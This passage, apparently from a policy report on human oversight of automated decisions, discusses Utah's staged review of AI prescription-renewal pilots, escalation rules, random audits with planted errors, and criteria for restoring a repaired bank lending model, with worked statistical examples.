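| Review a sample afterwards | 5–10% a month | 10% a month |

The Nolla figures come from the company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Review can be loosened only if Nolla's system agrees with physicians 95% of the time and causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. Advance approval must also last at least four weeks, and full review afterwards at least eight. Patients can message a physician at any time.

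Utah later changed Doctronic's threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before its review can loosen, instead of 250 in total. This is a sensible correction. If 200 of the first 250 renewals were for blood pressure medicines and five were for blood thinners, the total would provide almost no evidence about blood thinners.

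The numbers of cases are large enough to reveal a bad system but too small to rule out a rare danger. If Nolla's system agreed with physicians only 90% of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement in 100 cases. But if 100 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, and with 500 patients, about 0.6%. Those limits may be acceptable for acne creams, but they would be much less reassuring for a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

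Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of quality. A physician who sees the AI's answer may go along with it, and both may be wrong. Disagreement doesn't always mean the AI made a mistake. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of its own system in 500 urgent-care cases, in which experts preferred the AI's work in 36.1% of the cases where its diagnosis differed from the clinician's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly addresses this in its *Regulatory Relief Process* by expecting companies to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. If two physicians disagree on 8% of cases, a 5% disagreement rate with the AI isn't alarming.

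In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer about safety at the time, but it did not address whether the later, lighter review would be enough.

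Early results are inconclusive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents in an update after about three months, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. But physicians were still approving everything in advance, so the pilot had not yet tested looser review. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits.

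People and companies remain responsible even as review loosens. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but when only a sample is reviewed, that physician may never have seen it. This could put them in something like Elish's moral crumple zone. The state reduces this risk by requiring companies to insure themselves or hold malpractice insurance that covers AI. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

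### Escalation rules

An escalation rule specifies in advance when software must hand a case to a person. Doctronic's system must hand over a case if it finds conflicting information, if the case falls outside medical guidelines, or if the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. For example, a clinician takes over if a pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also demand a physician. The Financial Stability Board's triggers for approval of an AI agent's actions are similar.

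Rules that escalate cases based on an AI's risk score have the best evidence, again from breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which extends escalation to additional scans. The trial invites women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigns them to an extra MRI scan or none. Its main measure is the number of advanced cancers that appear over the next 27 months.

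A bank that escalates only borderline cases, where the model is least sure, can miss errors the model makes with confidence. For example, if software mistakes monthly income for annual, the applicant falls far below the borderline and no officer sees the file. A rule that compares the stated income with a payslip would catch the error. Reviewers may still prefer to focus on borderline cases. In workshops on AI grading run by Faas and colleagues, participants felt better about concentrating on borderline answers than about checking everything, though the researchers did not measure whether participants caught more errors that way.

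Escalation also needs enough people to review the flagged cases. In the invented comparison, 5,750 flags over 250 working days make 23 a day, or about two hours' work at five minutes each. If a faulty update raises this to 150 a day, the work takes more than 12 hours. The bank has to decide beforehand whether unread cases wait or go through. It could also pause the model when flags jump, since that may be the earliest sign of a fault.

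Incentives can undermine any of these rules, because each escalation costs the company money. Utah's officials say they write agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. A bank could similarly avoid judging its lending team on the share of cases that software completes alone.

### Random samples and planted errors

Escalation rules can't catch errors that don't trigger them. To estimate how common those errors are, a bank has to have an auditor thoroughly examine a random sample of unflagged decisions. The MASAI researchers could count missed cancers because many soon caused symptoms or showed up in later tests. Lenders have more need of an audit because borrowers they wrongly refuse go elsewhere.

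Small samples are good at detecting large failures, but they can miss rare errors. In the invented comparison, the check passes 94,250 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about one error on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none. If the model starts getting 20% of decisions wrong and the check catches only 30% of those, nearly 16% of the unflagged decisions will be wrong. A sample of fifty files would then contain about eight errors. At 20 minutes per file, a reviewer could detect the failure with only about 17 hours of reading.

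The bank should sample important groups separately. If self-employed people make up a tenth of applicants, a random sample of 50 files will include only about five from them. Sampling also protects future customers more than present ones. When physicians review 10% of Nolla's prescriptions, nine patients in ten get no individual check, but the physicians should notice a pattern of bad prescriptions.

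Well-established statistics support random sampling, so the case for it doesn't depend on a trial in banking or medicine. But the results are only reliable if the auditor checks each file carefully. An auditor who spends 20 seconds on each file and agrees with the model will report a low error rate even if the model is often wrong.

The bank can use planted errors to test both supervisors and the officers who review individual files, provided it removes the invented files before any letters go out. It should also plant unusual files that the model decided correctly, because otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by overriding the model every time.

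The programming experiment is good evidence that planting errors can measure the share of errors reviewers catch, but not that it makes reviewers more careful. The measurement can also overstate that share, because people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. If officers review every decision and 1% are wrong, planting errors in another 1% doubles the number they encounter. This is less of a problem for flagged files, because about one in seven already contains a real error.

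A random sample may also turn up a kind of mistake that nobody expected, because it isn't limited to the kinds the bank thought to plant.

### Restoring automation after a failure

Utah's stages apply to new systems, but a bank could use a similar sequence to bring back a repaired model. Engineers should first explain the failure, reproduce the wrong refusals with the old version, and show that the new version decides the same files correctly. If nobody can reproduce the fault, the bank has no good reason to think that the repair removed it.

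The bank should test the model on fresh cases as well as the auditors' original 20, because engineers may have adjusted it to fit those 20. The bank can collect fresh cases by running the model in the background while officers decide, and it should set the pass mark before it sees the results. On the invented figures, 38 randomly chosen decisions without an error would be fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below the 7.6% threshold. Showing that the rate is back to about 1% takes far more decisions. The bank might audit 1,000 and allow up to 12 errors. A model with a 1% error rate would then pass about 80% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate about 4% of the time. The bank should also test the model separately on the group harmed by the original fault, for the same reason that Utah counts each group of medicines separately.

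Testing also costs money. If the imaginary bank decides 400 applications a day, using officers instead of a working model with flag-and-review costs about $13,800 more each day, or roughly $276,000 over 20 working days. But restarting a model that still gets 20% of decisions wrong would cost about $26,000 a day more than using officers. On these figures, the bank should restart the model once it thinks the chance that it is still broken is below about one in three. Few applicants would accept those odds, and a regulator probably wouldn't either, so the bank needs a stricter standard than one based only on its own costs.

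It can lower the risk by restoring the model gradually. Officers might approve every refusal at first, then review refusals soon after the letters go out, and finally read only flagged files and a random sample. Each step should depend on results, as in Utah, where a company that misses a benchmark can't advance just because time has passed. Someone other than the team that wants the model back should approve each step, as the state does for Nolla.

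The bank also needs a rule for when to return to advance approval. For example, it could do so if a monthly sample of 100 refusals contains more than five errors. A model with a 1% error rate would almost never exceed that limit by chance, while one with a 10% rate would exceed it about 94% of the time. The rule is useful only if enough officers are still available to resume the approvals.

No trial of restarts has tested these conditions. They are based on arithmetic and on practice with new systems. Utah's results may eventually show whether stages like these catch problems before review becomes less strict.
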